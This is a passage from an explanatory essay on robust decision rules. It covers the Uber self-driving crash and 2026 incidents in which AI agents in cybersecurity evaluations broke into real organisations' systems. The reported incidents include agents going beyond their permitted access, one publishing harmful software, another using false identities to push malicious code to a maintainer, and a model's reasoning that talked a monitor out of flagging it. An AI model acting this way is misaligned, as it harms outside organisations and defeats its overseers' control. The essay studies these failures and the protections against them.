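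Setting the reserve from experience would have been riskier. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber had recorded in autonomous mode involved hitting a pedestrian. If each trip counts as one quiet round, the Burg-entropy method described earlier lets the adversary raise the probability of a collision to only about 0.00004. The car would then slow down only if a collision were at least 26,000 times as bad as slowing unnecessarily. A death may well be that bad, but a quiet record also reflects operators taking over when the software failed.

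The car already had a second model in Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off whenever its own software was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber considered the braking system incompatible with its software at the time. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Braking whenever either system predicted a collision would have applied the maxmin idea without changing Uber's predictions. A simpler second model could have extended each object's recent movement in a straight line, whatever its class.

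A duty to ask would have required the software to alert the operator as soon as its classification became uncertain. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken three seconds to take control after a routine alert. If she had reacted as quickly to an alert 5.2 seconds before impact, when the classification first changed, she would have had control with 2.2 seconds left, enough time to stop. An alert at 3.8 seconds would have left her 0.8 seconds. Asking would have worked only if the software had alerted her at the first sign of uncertainty in the classification, which would also have produced many unnecessary alerts.

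The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

After the crash, Uber mainly corrected the model. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could brake up to the cap to reduce the severity of a collision it couldn't prevent. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have correctly identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber could fix the faulty assumptions because engineers had written them as explicit rules.

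### What the 2026 agents were told

The AI company Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that versions of its language model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a mock system and find hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the internet available, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

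At first, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that the targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. By then it had also found a fourth incident, from January. Its investigators compared the models' written reasoning with their answers to follow-up questions, and used tools that interpret a network's internal activity. They edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points to see whether their actions changed.

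Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence by itself, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

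An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then broke into unrelated systems, but stopped after recognising a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company, whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, also treated outside systems as part of the exercise. It had tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work.

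The reruns show which changes affected the models' behaviour.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets immediately before the action | Stopped in 90% |
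| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100%, compared with 5.5% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | Stronger evidence that the company was real | Engaged with its systems in about 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | Engaged in about 23%, mostly by only reading |
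| Opus 4.7 | Prohibition from the operator | Stopped in 100% |

It's unclear from the evidence what Mythos 5 believed. Describing a follow-up question as private raised the share of answers in which it acknowledged possible real harm from 13% to 27%. Its internal activity sometimes suggested doubts that it hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers those readings inconclusive. In reruns where a message stated unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to continue. METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the four incidents.

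The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another cybersecurity testing incident in August. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

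AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt led an agent to believe that it had to exceed the intended scope to solve the exercise. AISI can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent appears to have connected the open-source project to its task by mistake. The deception doesn't show that the agent knew the maintainer was real, because it would have had the same reason to deceive him if it thought he was a simulated character.

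### What a robust rule would have done for the agents

The incidents involved different defects. Mythos 5 and the research model considered that the targets might be real, then dismissed the possibility, so their world models included the hazard but underrated it. Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real, but in reruns of key moments it considered whether it might lack permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so it could represent the hazard but had left it out of its plan.

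Underrating the hazard may not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. When researchers interrupted one replay and asked how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. In the running example, where the critical probability is 1%, an expected-utility agent with a 5% estimate would stop. A relative-entropy penalty with θ at 20 would raise even a 1% estimate to about 60%. But stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's actions, so raising its estimate might not have changed them either. A separate program could apply the penalty and block the action, but it would need an estimate that the model couldn't lower to suit its plan.

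Contamination would have created a different problem. If the agent reserved some probability that each target was a real company's system, it would have to refuse the exercise's own target too. To exempt the permitted targets, the designers would need a list of them. They could then get the same protection, without any calculation, by telling the agent to attack nothing outside that list.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't taken part in the attack recognised much of the evidence that the original model explained away. If the original had been required to use the higher of its own and a copy's estimates of real harm, it would probably have stopped. A second model used this way should see the evidence but not the first model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor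 accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic came close to testing a duty to ask when it changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so. In every rerun from the point where it lost its original target, the model quit within four turns. In reruns from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. Such an option has to work, because the early version of Opus 4.6 went on to attack outside systems after failing to end its task.

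The designers' knowledge also differed between the incidents. Anthropic and its partner thought there was no internet connection, so they had no reason to write a warning model about it. AISI knew there was a connection and had accepted the risk with earlier models. By its own account, it did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

### Protections that do not depend on the agent's beliefs

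Cutting off an agent's network access protects outside organisations whether the agent thinks they are real, simulated or part of its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes isolation the default for cybersecurity evaluations. The test environment may connect only to the model, and evaluators should check this before every evaluation. AISI is adding fine-grained network controls and now requires a specific reason for internet access.

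Isolation can still fail. The exercises in Anthropic's July disclosure were supposed to have no internet access, but nobody had checked the connection properly. In another incident that month, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic therefore also asks its partners to have each model try to escape under close supervision before the evaluation begins.

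Anthropic has deployed a live classifier that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. Both organisations now also check that agents can solve an exercise by permitted means, because an impossible task gives an agent a reason to try other means.

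Anthropic also changed its guidance for evaluators' prompts, which should now list the permitted targets and actions and say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The old wording is a factual claim. If a configuration error makes it false, an agent that believes it can mistake an attack for something harmless. The new wording still applies if the connection is open, but it depends on the agent's obedience, which faded in the Mythos 5 reruns as the reminder became more distant.

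Training has reduced the problem but not removed it. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave differently against real targets.

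A hard limit also has to restrict the right action. Uber's testing rules restricted the car to mapped routes and 45 mph, which limited where it could cause harm and how severe a crash could be. But the cap on braking, which protected people from a sudden stop, increased the danger to anyone in front of the car. On that road, the Volvo could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared. If full braking had taken effect 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 19 mph instead of 39.
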